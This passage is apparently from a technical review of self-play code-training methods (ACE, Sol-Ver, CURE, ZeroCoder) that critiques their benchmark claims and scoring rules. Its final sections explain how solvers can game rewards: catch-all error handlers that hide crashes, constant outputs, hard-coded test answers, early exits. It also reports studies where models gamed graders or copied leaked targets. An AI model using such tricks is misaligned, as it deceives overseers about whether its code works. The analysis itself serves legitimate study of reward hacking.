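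ACE also trains in batches of four, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 8 to 128. KTO estimates its reference point from each batch by pairing every problem with an output written for a different one, so four examples give a noisy estimate. Neither choice stops KTO from working, and the ACE paper doesn't compare them with other settings.

### What "execution only" covers

According to Huang and colleagues, ACE's supervision comes "solely from execution outcomes". This is accurate for the adversary's labels, which depend only on which programs fail. The loop also needs no reference programs and no separate model to score answers. But the solver's data are filtered using the ground-truth tests, which carry 60% of the score and set the stricter of the two minimums. Checking a program against these tests means running it and comparing its results with expected outputs that came with the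 dataset.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes between the input a test generator gets when it writes a test and what its training required. PyTester, one of the systems it covers, works from a description and a function signature, but its training relied on running reference code. ACE's adversary also gets only the problem as input, but it trains against a solver whose own training used ground-truth tests.

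The ground-truth tests are the main safeguard against training the solver on programs that run without crashing but don't solve the problem. A program that always prints 0 has an r_adv of 1 on every problem. Without ground-truth tests, it would be an ideal training example, as would a program that catches its own errors and carries on, a risk that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The adversary adds a preference for programs that don't crash among those that do well on the ground-truth tests. It isn't rewarded for exposing wrong answers, which were far more common than crashes in the contest programs that Xie and colleagues checked.

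### The benchmark results

Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on held-out CodeContests problems, MBPP and LiveCodeBench (511 problems). They compared them mainly with ReasonFlux-Coder, the family of solver-verifier models that CURE produced. The table gives pass@1, followed by pass@10, in percent.

| Model | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (base) | 25.6 / 39.9 | 41.7 / 56.5 | 32.4 / 50.6 |
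| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 33.3 / 50.6 | 24.0 / 31.4 | 33.2 / 43.4 |
| ACE, 4B | 35.8 / 52.3 | 46.7 / 60.1 | 37.5 / 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 24.1 / 39.8 | 23.2 / 40.2 | 30.4 / 43.7 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 29.5 / 51.7 | 26.4 / 43.1 | 33.5 / 47.2 |
| ACE, 7B | 28.8 / 54.2 | 29.3 / 43.7 | 38.9 / 49.9 |

ACE raised pass@1 over its base model in every case, by 5.0 to 10.2 points at 4B parameters and 4.7 to 8.5 points at 7B. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement selected the work as one of 21 spotlights among its 110 accepted papers (*Accepted Papers*, 2026).

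ACE's results against ReasonFlux only partly match the paper's summary. According to the abstract, ACE gains 3 to 7 points in pass@1 over strong solver-verifier baselines. ReasonFlux is the only such baseline in the table, and ACE's margins over it are 2.5, 22.7 and 4.3 points at 4B and −0.7, 2.9 and 5.4 points at 7B. Only two of the six are within the stated range. According to the text, ACE also gains 2 to 4 points on MBPP at both sizes, but the 7B model's pass@1 was 28.8% against ReasonFlux's 29.5%. It did score higher than ReasonFlux on MBPP with five or ten attempts.

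Some of these margins are too small to mean much. The data that CURE's developers released on Hugging Face include 239 CodeContests and 221 MBPP test problems. With sets this small, one problem changes the score by about 0.4 points, and a score near 30% has a standard error of up to three points. Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise than this suggests, but Huang and colleagues report neither error bars nor the size of their CodeContests test set.

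Their figures show that ACE made the model's answers longer in four of the six comparisons with the base model, although they report that it makes answers shorter, citing a 12% drop in tokens on MBPP at 4B and similar trends elsewhere. At 7B, answers grew by 30% on MBPP and by 59% on CodeContests, and on LiveCodeBench they became 2.8 times as long. The accuracy gains at 7B follow the same order, at 4.7, 6.1 and 8.5 points, so the 7B model may have learned partly to reason for longer before it writes code. The 4B model doesn't fit this explanation, since its largest gain came on MBPP, where its answers got shorter.

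### Baselines that other papers measured differently

Several models in ACE's table also appear in other papers, sometimes with very different scores. The next table compares pass@1 in ACE's paper with the one-attempt accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported for CURE. It also includes later measurements from Hu and colleagues and from *CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a planner and a coder to work together.

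| Model and benchmark | Huang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MBPP | 24.1 | 66.3 | – | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CodeContests | 23.2 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 30.4 | 26.9 | 27.0 | – |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, MBPP | 29.5 | 70.2 | – | – |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, CodeContests | 26.4 | 25.9 | 25.5 | – |
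| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 33.5 | 31.2 | 31.2 | – |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, MBPP | 33.3 | 89.5 | – | – |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, CodeContests | 24.0 | 54.6 | – | – |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, LiveCodeBench | 33.2 | 74.9 | – | – |

At 7B, the four papers roughly agree on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench but differ by about 40 points on MBPP. ACE's table also suggests a problem with MBPP, because its 4B base model scores 25.6% there and 41.7% on CodeContests, even though MBPP is much easier.

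A likely cause is that MBPP problems require a Python function, while ACE's prompt requires a script that reads with `input()` and writes with `print()`. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), which trained a model on CodeContests and tested it on MBPP, had to convert MBPP's tests to an input/output format. If ACE's conversion or prompt was faulty, programs with correct logic would have failed. Wang and colleagues designed their prompts to reduce such errors and measured a formatting error rate of 0.08% for the 7B base model's programs, but Huang and colleagues report no such rate. ACE's gains on MBPP may therefore come partly from learning the expected format, which makes them weak evidence that the adversary made the code more correct.

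The ReasonFlux scores at 4B are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained that model from Qwen3-4B in its long-reasoning form, while ACE started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In ACE's measurements, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B scores 17.7 points below ACE's untrained base model on CodeContests. Its score in CURE's measurements is more than twice as high. A limit on answer length that cut off its reasoning could produce such a gap, but ACE's paper doesn't state its limit. Whatever the cause, the 22.7-point lead is not evidence that an adversary trains a better solver than a verifier does.

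Beating another baseline in ACE's paper, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, shows very little, because it scores only 5.0% on CodeContests and 4.7% on LiveCodeBench. Hu and colleagues measured 2.6% and 4.1% for the version without instruction training, and 20.9% and 28.8% for the version with it. The low scores in ACE's paper suggest that Huang and colleagues tested the version without it, although they describe their baselines as instruction-tuned.

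The 7B model's results on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench are therefore the most reliable. On these benchmarks, the base model scores only two to four points higher than other groups measured, and ACE adds 6.1 and 8.5 points, respectively. ACE's leads over ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, 2.9 and 5.4 points, are closer to the size of the disagreements between papers.

### The plateau and the types of input

For both models, accuracy rose over the first rounds and levelled off after four or five. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed tenth of the training problems, and they interpreted the plateau as a stable state between solver and adversary. Accuracy may also have levelled off for simpler reasons. The solver sees the same few hundred problems in every round, and after a few rounds it may have learned all it can from its own best programs. The accuracy curves can't distinguish these possibilities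 because they don't show how often the adversary still breaks the solver's programs.

Huang and colleagues sorted inputs from the last round into types, using fixed rules about length, value ranges and structure, to find out what the adversary had learned to write.

| Type of input | Share |
|---|---|
| Boundary or extreme values | 30.2% |
| Unusual but valid formatting | 24.1% |
| Several difficult conditions at once | 22.7% |
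| Large inputs | 12.3% |
| Other | 10.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the adversary did not settle on a single type of input. The spread supports that, but some of the reported percentages aren't whole numbers, as they should be for a sample of 100 inputs with one type each. The paper also doesn't report the mix for the first round, so the variety may come from the prompt, which names most of these types, rather than the training. It doesn't report how many inputs of each type were legal or crashed a program either. Nearly a quarter of the inputs test formatting, and a program that crashes on an extra space has a fault in how it reads input, not necessarily in its method.

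*LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends a stricter check for testers trained this way, which is to freeze the tester and try it on new problems and on faulty programs from other sources, including other model families. Huang and colleagues didn't run this check, so the only evidence that the adversary improved is its effect on the solver.

### Removing one part at a time

Three ablations measure that effect, each by removing or replacing one component. All use the 4B model, the full training set and five rounds. Scores are pass@1 in percent.

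| Version | Training problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACE | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Random inputs in place of the adversary's | 41.8 | 30.7 |
| No KTO, so the adversary never trains | 40.8 | 24.9 |
| No supervised fine-tuning of the solver | 41.2 | 22.9 |

The full method does best in both columns. But its CodeContests score is 34.8% here and 46.7% in the benchmark table, with the same base model, training data and number of rounds. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used different test problems or sampling settings, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. If both tables describe the same test, the full method at 34.8% did worse than the untrained model at 41.7%, and every ablated version did worse still. Until someone resolves this, readers can use the ablations only to rank the four versions against each other, and the 4B model's five-point gain on CodeContests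 is in doubt.

Without KTO, the adversary is still prompted for challenging inputs, yet its inputs led to a score of 24.9%, lower than the 30.7% from a generator with no adversarial aim. An untrained adversary may produce more illegal inputs, which push out good programs as the empty list pushed out D. In that case, KTO would help mainly by repairing damage done by the adversarial prompt. The comparison with random inputs best isolates the value of a trained adversary, and the gap there is 4.1 points on CodeContests and 4.4 on the training problems. The second figure rests on about 4,500 problems, so it isn't an accident of which problems were in the set. But the solver had trained on those problems, and the paper gives a single score for each version, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

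The version without fine-tuning has the lowest CodeContests score. It trains the solver by KTO on feedback from the adversary's inputs, so it comes closest of the four versions to learning from crashes alone. The paper doesn't say whether this training still used the ground-truth tests. If it didn't, the 11.9-point drop reflects both a different training method and the loss of the only signal about correct answers.

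None of these versions removes the adversary entirely. A run that chose programs by r_GT alone would show how much the solver gains from training on its own programs that pass ground-truth tests. Dou and colleagues made a similar comparison for CURE, which also uses ground-truth tests. They trained three models on the same data, once with CURE and once with plain GRPO, which rewards only the solver. Across four benchmarks, plain GRPO had the higher pass@1 in nine of the twelve model-benchmark pairs. On Qwen3-4B, it reached 78.5% on MBPP and 28.7% on CodeContests, against 75.7% and 24.2% for CURE. Training a tester as well brought no consistent benefit in that comparison, and ACE's experiments don't rule out the same result for its adversary.

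## Loops in which the tester also predicts the answer

ACE's adversary cannot expose program B, which never crashes but leaves out items equal to n. A verifier can expose it because it predicts an output for every input it writes. But when a program's output differs from the prediction, the execution table doesn't show which one is wrong.

Suppose a model has written programs A, B and C for the counting problem and then writes three tests. It predicts the first and third outputs correctly. For the second, it misreads "at most 5" as "less than 5" and predicts 1 instead of 2.

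| Program | Test 1: [3, 8, 4], n = 5, predicted 2 | Test 2: [3, 8, 5], n = 5, predicted 1 | Test 3: [3, 5], n = 7, predicted 2 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Program B passes every test, while A, the only correct program, fails one. DSTC and Sol-Ver have to choose their training data from a table like this one. CURE has ground-truth tests in addition to such a table.

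### DSTC: joining each program to a test

Liu and colleagues built DSTC in 2024 to improve a code model without any ground-truth tests. The model writes several programs and several tests for each instruction, and DSTC runs every program on every test. It picks the program that passes the most tests. Among the tests that program passes, it then picks the one that the fewest programs pass. For the rejected side, it picks the easiest test that at least one program fails. Among the programs that fail that test, it then picks the one that passes the fewest tests.

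DSTC then joins each program and its test into a single text and trains on the two texts with DPO or KTO. The preferred program passes its test and the rejected program fails its own, so the execution results support the preference even when a test is wrong. In the example, DSTC would prefer program B joined to Test 2 over program C joined to Test 3 because B passes its test and C fails, even though program B and Test 2 are both wrong.

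Liu and colleagues checked the selected programs with tests from a much larger model. With StarCoder2-15B-Instruct as the code model, 51.9% of the preferred programs were correct, compared with 45.1% for a baseline selection. Only 36.9% of the pairs had a correct program ranked above a wrong one, compared with 26.2% for the baseline. DPO training on DSTC's pairs raised the model's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 74.4%, or four more problems out of 164. The selection mattered more with KTO, which reached 73.8% with DSTC's data but fell to 62.8% without it.

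### Sol-Ver: treating agreement as correctness

DSTC builds its training data once, while Sol-Ver repeats the process for three rounds and trains the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, in both roles. Lin and colleagues also had the model write the problems. They showed it random pieces of open-source code and problem formats from existing benchmarks, and obtained 103,280 problem descriptions after removing duplicates.

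Some invented problems have no clear answer. In one example from the paper, the function must return the longest string in a list, but it must also return None if the strings have different lengths. For "dog", "cat" and "elephant", the correct output is "elephant" under the first requirement and None under the second. If the program and the test agree on this problem, that only shows that both are based on the same interpretation of contradictory requirements.

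For each problem, Sol-Ver goes through five steps:

1. The solver writes several programs and explains its reasoning in comments.
2. The verifier lists the kinds of input the function should handle, including unusual and difficult ones, and writes an input for each.
3. The verifier works out the output for each input several times, reasoning step by step, and Sol-Ver keeps the most common answer.
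4. Sol-Ver selects tests that together run as many branches of the program as possible and have varied outputs. If every expected output were True, a program that always returned True would pass.
5. Sol-Ver runs the programs on the selected tests. If at least one program passes all of them, it treats that program and the tests as correct.

Sol-Ver uses the last step, the *agreement rule*, as its answer key. The model first trains on the agreed programs and tests by supervised fine-tuning, then on preference pairs by DPO. Each solver pair has an agreed program as the preferred example and a program that failed the tests as the rejected one. For the verifier, the preferred example is the agreed output, and the rejected one is a different output that the model predicted for the same input but that lost the vote, along with the reasoning behind it.

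In the table above, the agreement rule accepts program B and all three tests, and program A becomes a rejected example. If any of the losing predictions for [3, 8, 5] was 2, which is the correct output, it also becomes a rejected example, and training makes both roles less likely to produce the right answer.

The rule is safer when mistakes are unrelated. If the verifier had miscounted and predicted 7, no program would have passed Test 2, and Sol-Ver would have discarded the problem. Many problems can be lost this way, because one wrong prediction fails every correct program. If each of a suite's five tests is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only about a third of the time.

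In the first round, only 45% of problems had a program that passed all the tests. Lin and colleagues tried to recover some of the other problems by accepting programs that passed only a certain share of the tests. The next table gives the percentage scores after training on each version of the data.

| Share of tests a preferred program must pass | Training pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
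| Above 0% | 25,525 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Above 50% | 20,457 | 37.0 | 25.8 |
| Above 75% | 13,158 | 40.8 | 26.2 |
| 100% | 12,525 | 40.8 | 26.0 |

The untrained model scored 38.6% on MBPP, so training with the two loosest rules lowered its score, even though they supplied far more data. The strict rule also has a drawback, because the problems it discards are probably harder on average than the ones it keeps.

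### What the verifier learned in Sol-Ver

Llama 3.1 8B started out as a much weaker verifier than solver. It solved 38.6% of the MBPP problems, but the benchmark's own solution passed all of the model's tests on only 18.6% of the problems. Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting raised the second figure to 31.4%.

Even the improved tests were a poor guide to which programs were correct. When Lin and colleagues used them to choose among several sampled programs, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. The 38.6% comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Programs sampled at random are often somewhat worse, which may explain part of the drop, but useful tests should have made up for that.

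Three rounds of training improved every measure. Output accuracy in this table is the share of outputs the verifier predicted correctly for the benchmarks' own inputs. The false positive rate is how often programs known to be faulty pass the generated tests, so lower is better.

| Measure | Untrained | After round 1 | After round 3 | Reported relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, problems solved | 38.60% | 40.80% | 41.00% | 6.17% |
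| MBPP, output accuracy | 42.68% | 49.50% | 51.76% | 17.54% |
| MBPP, false positive rate | 12.75% | 10.32% | 9.60% | 24.71% |
| LiveCodeBench, problems solved | 18.23% | 25.97% | 27.24% | 33.08% |
| LiveCodeBench, output accuracy | 20.14% | 37.09% | 41.50% | 51.47% |
| LiveCodeBench, false positive rate | 20.76% | 19.34% | 18.63% | 10.26% |

The paper's main results are relative gains of 19.63% for writing programs and 17.49% for writing tests, each averaged over the two benchmarks. In the NeurIPS abstract, Lin and colleagues call the second figure a gain in "test generation accuracy", but it is the mean relative fall in false positives, (24.71 + 10.26) / 2.

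Accuracy at predicting outputs improved much more than that, rising by 21% of its starting value on MBPP and by 106% on LiveCodeBench. The table's 17.54% and 51.47% are smaller because they are percentages of the final score. The 33.08% gain for LiveCodeBench programs has the same problem. Relative to the starting score, that gain is 49%, and the average gain in code generation is about 28% instead of 19.63%.

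In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to convert seconds to whole minutes, and the input is 3,781 seconds. The verifier's prediction improved from 3 in the first round to 61 in the second and 63, the correct answer, in the third.

The evidence that the tests became better at catching faults is weaker. Lin and colleagues measured output accuracy on inputs that came with the benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the verifier chose revealing inputs of its own. The false positive rate does depend on the inputs the verifier chose, but they used 400 faulty programs per benchmark, and the fall on LiveCodeBench amounts to about nine programs, or roughly one standard error.

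On LiveCodeBench, the first round accounted for 7.7 of the 9.0 points gained in problems solved and 17 of the 21 points gained in output accuracy. The starting model had no instruction training, so some of this early gain may come from learning the expected format. Lin and colleagues report no run with a fixed verifier, which would have shown how much the solver gained from training both roles.

### CURE: rewarding tests that separate right from wrong

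CURE avoids the agreement rule by using ground-truth tests to decide which programs are correct. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on both the generated and the ground-truth tests. It sets each program's reward to the number of ground-truth tests passed, and counts a program as correct only if it passes all of them. Wang and colleagues accurately describe CURE as needing no ground-truth code, since it uses no reference solutions, but someone still has to supply correct tests.

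The reward for a generated test depends on how the correct programs do on it:

- If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail.
- If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

This estimates μ, the correct program's expected lead per test, up to a constant factor. The next table applies the estimate to the counting problem, assuming the ground-truth tests have exposed B and C as incorrect. The last column shows a simpler reward, which gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass and 0 to the rest.

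| Test | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 4], n = 5, predicted 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [3, 5], n = 7, predicted 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 8, 5], n = 5, predicted 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 8, 5], n = 5, predicted 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| [3, 8, 5], n = 5, predicted 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple reward scores the easy first test the same as the two tests that expose a fault. A verifier can therefore earn the most by choosing inputs whose outputs are easy to get right, but wrong programs usually handle those inputs too. This produces a permissive tester, whose tests are correct but let nearly every program pass. The simple reward also treats the last two tests alike, although predicting 1, unlike predicting 7, helps a wrong program.

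As printed, CURE's formula multiplies over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, which would make a positive reward impossible. The paper's text describes the version above. Even in that version, every test meets the first condition automatically when none of the 16 programs is correct, so a nonsensical test that all 16 fail earns the highest possible reward. Unless the trainer skips problems with no correct program, it will reward wrong tests on the hardest ones.

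Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each reward. CURE's reward gave lower error rates, with p_01 at 36.5% instead of 42.2% and p_00 at 9.1% instead of 14.7%. If 80% of the tests are correct in both cases, μ rises from 0.43 to 0.49. The improvement is moderate, and wrong programs still pass more than a third of the correct tests.

### CURE's results at three sizes

Wang and colleagues used about 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems for training and five benchmarks for testing. The next table shows average scores across the five benchmarks. "Best of 16" is the accuracy when the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests and submits the program that passes the most tests.

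| Model | Correct tests | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3% | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| After CURE | 60.0% | 34.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| After CURE | 82.9% | 42.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, long reasoning | 52.4% | 63.4% | 69.0% |
| After CURE | 78.5% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

The tests improved far more than the programs. At 7B and 14B, accuracy also rose more when choosing the best of 16 programs than when writing just one. The 4B model had less room to improve because it already reasoned at length before answering. Its single-program accuracy rose by only 1.5 points on average, and the paper gives the gain on LiveCodeBench as 0.4 points in the main results but 1.4 in the error analysis. The 4B model benefited more clearly in speed. Among useful tests, CURE gave shorter answers a higher reward, and after training the model needed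 about 65% as many tokens to write a test as before.

Another group's measurements support the larger gains. On four of the five benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that CURE raised best-of-16 accuracy from 22.1% to 32.9% at 7B and from 33.2% to 41.8% at 14B. To separate better testing from better programming, they also used different testers to choose among programs written by the untrained 7B model. Tests from the CURE-trained 7B model raised the accuracy of the chosen program to 31.0%, so most of the 7B gain came from the tests.

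The gain in single programs is harder to credit to the tester. CURE rewards programs only for passing ground-truth tests. The generated tests don't count toward the solver's reward, so training the tester can affect the solver only through their shared parameters. This may explain why Dou and colleagues found no consistent advantage for CURE over plain GRPO, which trains only the solver.

In one further experiment, Wang and colleagues did use generated tests to reward a solver. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps, once with ground-truth tests and once with tests written by the CURE-trained 4B model. Both runs improved the model's programs, tests and best-of-16 accuracy by similar amounts. This shows that generated tests can replace labelled ones for a new model, but not that a model can supervise itself, because the 4B tester had already trained with ground-truth tests. The tester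 was also much better at coding. It solved 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, while the 14B model solved 33.5% before this training.

### Whether the tests lose their value as solvers improve

ACE is based on the argument that a verifier's tests *saturate*, or stop separating good programs from bad ones, once the solver handles every input whose output the verifier can work out. Huang and colleagues attribute this to verification itself, not to weak verifiers, which implies that better training wouldn't solve it.

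The argument holds for some faults. If a program fails only on lists of 100,000 items, a verifier that works by written reasoning is unlikely to predict the right output. But many faults show up on small inputs, as program B's does on [3, 8, 5]. Training also widens the range of outputs a verifier can predict. On Codeforces problems, CURE raised the 14B model's share of correct tests from 20.7% to 82.3%. The trained model solved only 12.1% of those problems with one program, but 25.9% when it used its tests to choose the best of 16.

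Huang and colleagues support their argument with one worked example and accuracy curves over training rounds for the two kinds of loop. Accuracy can level off for many reasons, and the curves don't show how many tests still discriminate. Even a direct count of discriminating tests could mislead. Suppose every test is correct and catches each wrong program 40% of the time, independently. If half of all programs are wrong, about 97% of tests will catch at least one wrong program out of 16. If only 5% are wrong, that share drops to 28%, even though the tests are just as good.

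A better measure is p_01, the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test. If Huang and colleagues are right, p_01 should rise towards 1 as the solver improves, even when the verifier keeps training. A steady p_01, with tests that remain mostly correct, would be evidence against their claim. Neither the ACE paper nor the CURE paper reports how p_01 changes during training.

The closest evidence comes from *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model as both solver and verifier without ground-truth tests. ZeroCoder uses a selection rule to pick programs based on their agreement with the generated tests, and rewards those programs. It rewards a test if one of the selected programs passes it, and adds a bonus for catching *mutants*, which are copies of that program with small deliberate changes, such as replacing `<=` with `<`.

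Training both the solver and the tester raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four coding benchmarks from 34.7% to as much as 39.8%. When Fan and colleagues trained only the solver, accuracy fell to 31.1% with tests written in advance and to 32.9% with tests written during training. They suggest that the untrained tester's tests could not keep up with the solver. If so, the solution is to train the tester, which contradicts the claim that verification itself is the obstacle.

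But wrong tests could also explain the decline. The solver-only runs rewarded a program only if it passed every generated test, so a correct program could lose the reward because of one wrong prediction. Wrong tests could also explain a result in *ATGen* (2025), which trains a test generator by reinforcement learning. A solver's reward for passing tests stagnated when an untrained model wrote the tests and rose higher when the trained generator wrote them. Saturated tests should produce rewards near the maximum, so a reward that stays low suggests that the tests are wrong or unsuitable.

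A cleaner comparison removes only the bonus for catching mutants. It uses a version of ZeroCoder that adjusts its selection rule with ten labelled problems, because Fan and colleagues found that fixed rules could pick more wrong programs as training went on. With the bonus, this version reached 42.2%, close to the 43.2% from training with ground-truth solutions and tests. Without the bonus, it reached 35.3%, barely above the untrained model. Tests that predict outputs can therefore keep helping a solver, but nearly all the benefit here depended on rewarding the verifier for finding faults.

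The same paper also contains the best evidence for saturation. On LiveCodeBench, 99.4% of the tests from an untrained Qwen3-4B were correct, but the average test caught only 9.3% of mutants. After training with the ten labelled problems, the average test caught 9.6%. For the 7B model, this share rose from 6.2% to 18.0%. The 4B verifier's tests thus remained accurate but easy to pass, even though its reward was higher for harder tests. Its solver still improved from 30.4% to 35.8%, so the loop worked even with tests that caught few mutants. Mutants are also an imperfect stand-in for a solver's actual mistakes.

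Results from stronger models offer little support for saturation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose 4.0 points, from 44.3% to 48.3%, when it used its own tests to choose the best of 16 programs. The stronger GPT-4.1-mini gained 5.2 points, from 59.2% to 64.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nearly 11 points on Codeforces with CoSPlay, which also relies on predicted outputs. These gains come from choosing and revising programs, not from training, and newer models may behave differently. But they show that a good solver can still write wrong programs that its own tests expose.

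If a verifier's tests saturate, an adversary is only a partial replacement. It can test large inputs whose outputs nobody has predicted, but it detects only crashes and timeouts.

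## How either role can score without better code

In ACE, a program succeeds on an adversarial input if it ends normally, so the solver can score by writing a better program or one that hides its errors. The adversary can also score without exposing a real fault, because its input counts as desirable if it crashes some programs and not others.

### Programs that hide their errors

Program C from the counting problem crashes when no item in the list is greater than n. A catch-all error handler stops the crash without repairing the method:

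```python
def count_c_masked(items, n):
    try:
        return count_c(items, n)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

For the input [3, 5] with n = 7, the correct answer is 2. Program C crashes and the masked version returns 0. Both are wrong, but ACE counts the masked version's result as a success.

C's handler also affects the other programs and the adversary. The next table compares the results before and after C gets it, using the four programs and three inputs from the earlier example of ACE's scoring.

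| | C crashes | C hides its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of C | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Score of A, which is correct | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Label of [3, 5], n = 7 | desirable | undesirable |
| Label of ["x", 4], n = 5 | discarded | desirable |

The malformed input ["x", 4] no longer crashes every program. Unless a separate check catches it, ACE keeps the input, rewards the adversary for it and lowers A's score for crashing. ACE also trains the adversary to avoid [3, 5] with n = 7, the only one of the three inputs that had exposed C.

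The same thing happens at ACE's full size. A program that passes all ten ground-truth tests and crashes on 6 of 16 adversarial inputs scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 10/16 = 0.85. Wrapping it in a handler that returns a fixed output would add 0.4 × 6/16 = 0.15 without making any answer correct, unless that output happened to be right. A second program that hides the same six crashes but passes only nine of the ten ground-truth tests scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94 and outranks the first. Each failed ground-truth test lowers the score by 0.06 and each crash lowers it by 0.025, so hiding three crashes raises the score by more than an extra wrong answer lowers it.

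Selection can then spread the habit quickly. ACE selects two candidates per problem. If all 16 candidates share a flaw and only two hide it with handlers, ACE selects those two, so handlers go from an eighth of the candidates to all of the training examples for that problem.

Huang and colleagues name defensive error handling as a risk and suggest stronger test constraints or regularization, but they don't measure how often ACE's programs use it. Masking errors this way can't explain ACE's benchmark gains, because the benchmarks check outputs, though it could have reduced them.

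Rejecting every program that contains a catch-all handler would also reject some legitimate programs, since Python scripts often use a handler to stop reading when the input runs out. The rule is also easy to get around. Program C could begin with `if n >= max(items): return 0`, which hides the same crash on every non-empty list. Program D begins with the same condition but returns `len(items)`, which is correct. A rule about the form of the code can't distinguish these two programs. Comparing their outputs would, but that requires a correct answer for every adversarial input, which ACE was designed to do without.

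### Constant answers and known tests

Ground-truth tests limit masking, but a solver can exploit them too if the expected answers are predictable. Suppose a problem asks for YES or NO, and eight of its ten ground-truth tests expect YES. A program that always prints YES passes 80% of the tests and never crashes. It scores 0.88 and meets both of ACE's minimums for training data.

Lin and colleagues counter this weakness in Sol-Ver by varying the expected outputs. With five YES tests and five NO tests, the constant program would pass only half and miss ACE's minimum. But when a model predicts the expected outputs, as in Sol-Ver, a preference for variety may favour mistakes, because a wrong prediction often produces a value that no other test has. Lin and colleagues give no figures on how often the solver wrote constant programs or how much varying the outputs helped.

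A solver can also write a program that stores the answers to tests it has seen. For the counting problem, the program could check whether the list is [3, 8, 5] and n is 5, return 2 if so, and use a faulty method for everything else. If a problem statement shows one of its ten ground-truth tests as an example, this can lift a program from seven passes to eight, which is enough to meet ACE's minimum. ACE's prompt tells the solver to compute its output from the input and not to reproduce the examples. That instruction may help, but a program that stores the example's answer still gets the higher score.

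Hidden tests are a stronger defence, because a program can't store answers the model has never seen. They also take a lot of work to produce, since each one needs a correct expected output. On a problem with only three to five tests, hiding some leaves few to show the model. In ACE, new adversarial inputs don't replace hidden tests, because a program with stored answers passes them as long as it doesn't crash.

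### Gaming that appeared during training

The masking and constant-answer examples show what the scoring rules allow. Other experiments have recorded models learning closely related tricks.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the nearest match to error masking. In its coding tasks, the grader called a test function that the model could define itself, and accepted the program if that function raised no exception. ACE applies the same standard to adversarial inputs. After reinforcement learning, the model gamed the grader in 49.8% of its answers when the evaluation used the training prompt. A program can also game a test by exiting before the test reaches its check, which *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists among the known forms of gaming in code training. In ACE, a script that exited early without an error would pass on an adversarial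 input, but it would fail a ground-truth test because it produced no output.

*Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Smaller models often copied the slow reference program they were meant to replace, or wrapped it in an error handler. The paper gives a convincing reason why this spreads on hard tasks. When a model can't produce a working program, gamed answers may be the only ones that earn a reward, and GRPO then strongly reinforces them. A lone success among 16 answers gets a relative score of about +3.9, compared with +1 when half of them succeed. The countermeasures were a stronger starting model and a format check that gave zero reward to any answer using the reference library's functional operators. The check is easy to run, but it also bans honest uses of those operators.

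Models can also look for the answer outside the problem. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models that worked on whole code repositories recovered the target code from build folders, archives and caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one family of tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so much of what the run reinforced was copying. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files, but this approach depends on somebody finding each leak first. ACE has no reference program to copy, but its sandbox must still prevent the solver from accessing the expected outputs.

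*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled measurement of gaming. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and can change both. Training rewards it when the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the arithmetic is right. An answer counts as gamed if it passes the test but fails the separate check, which makes an exact count of gaming possible.

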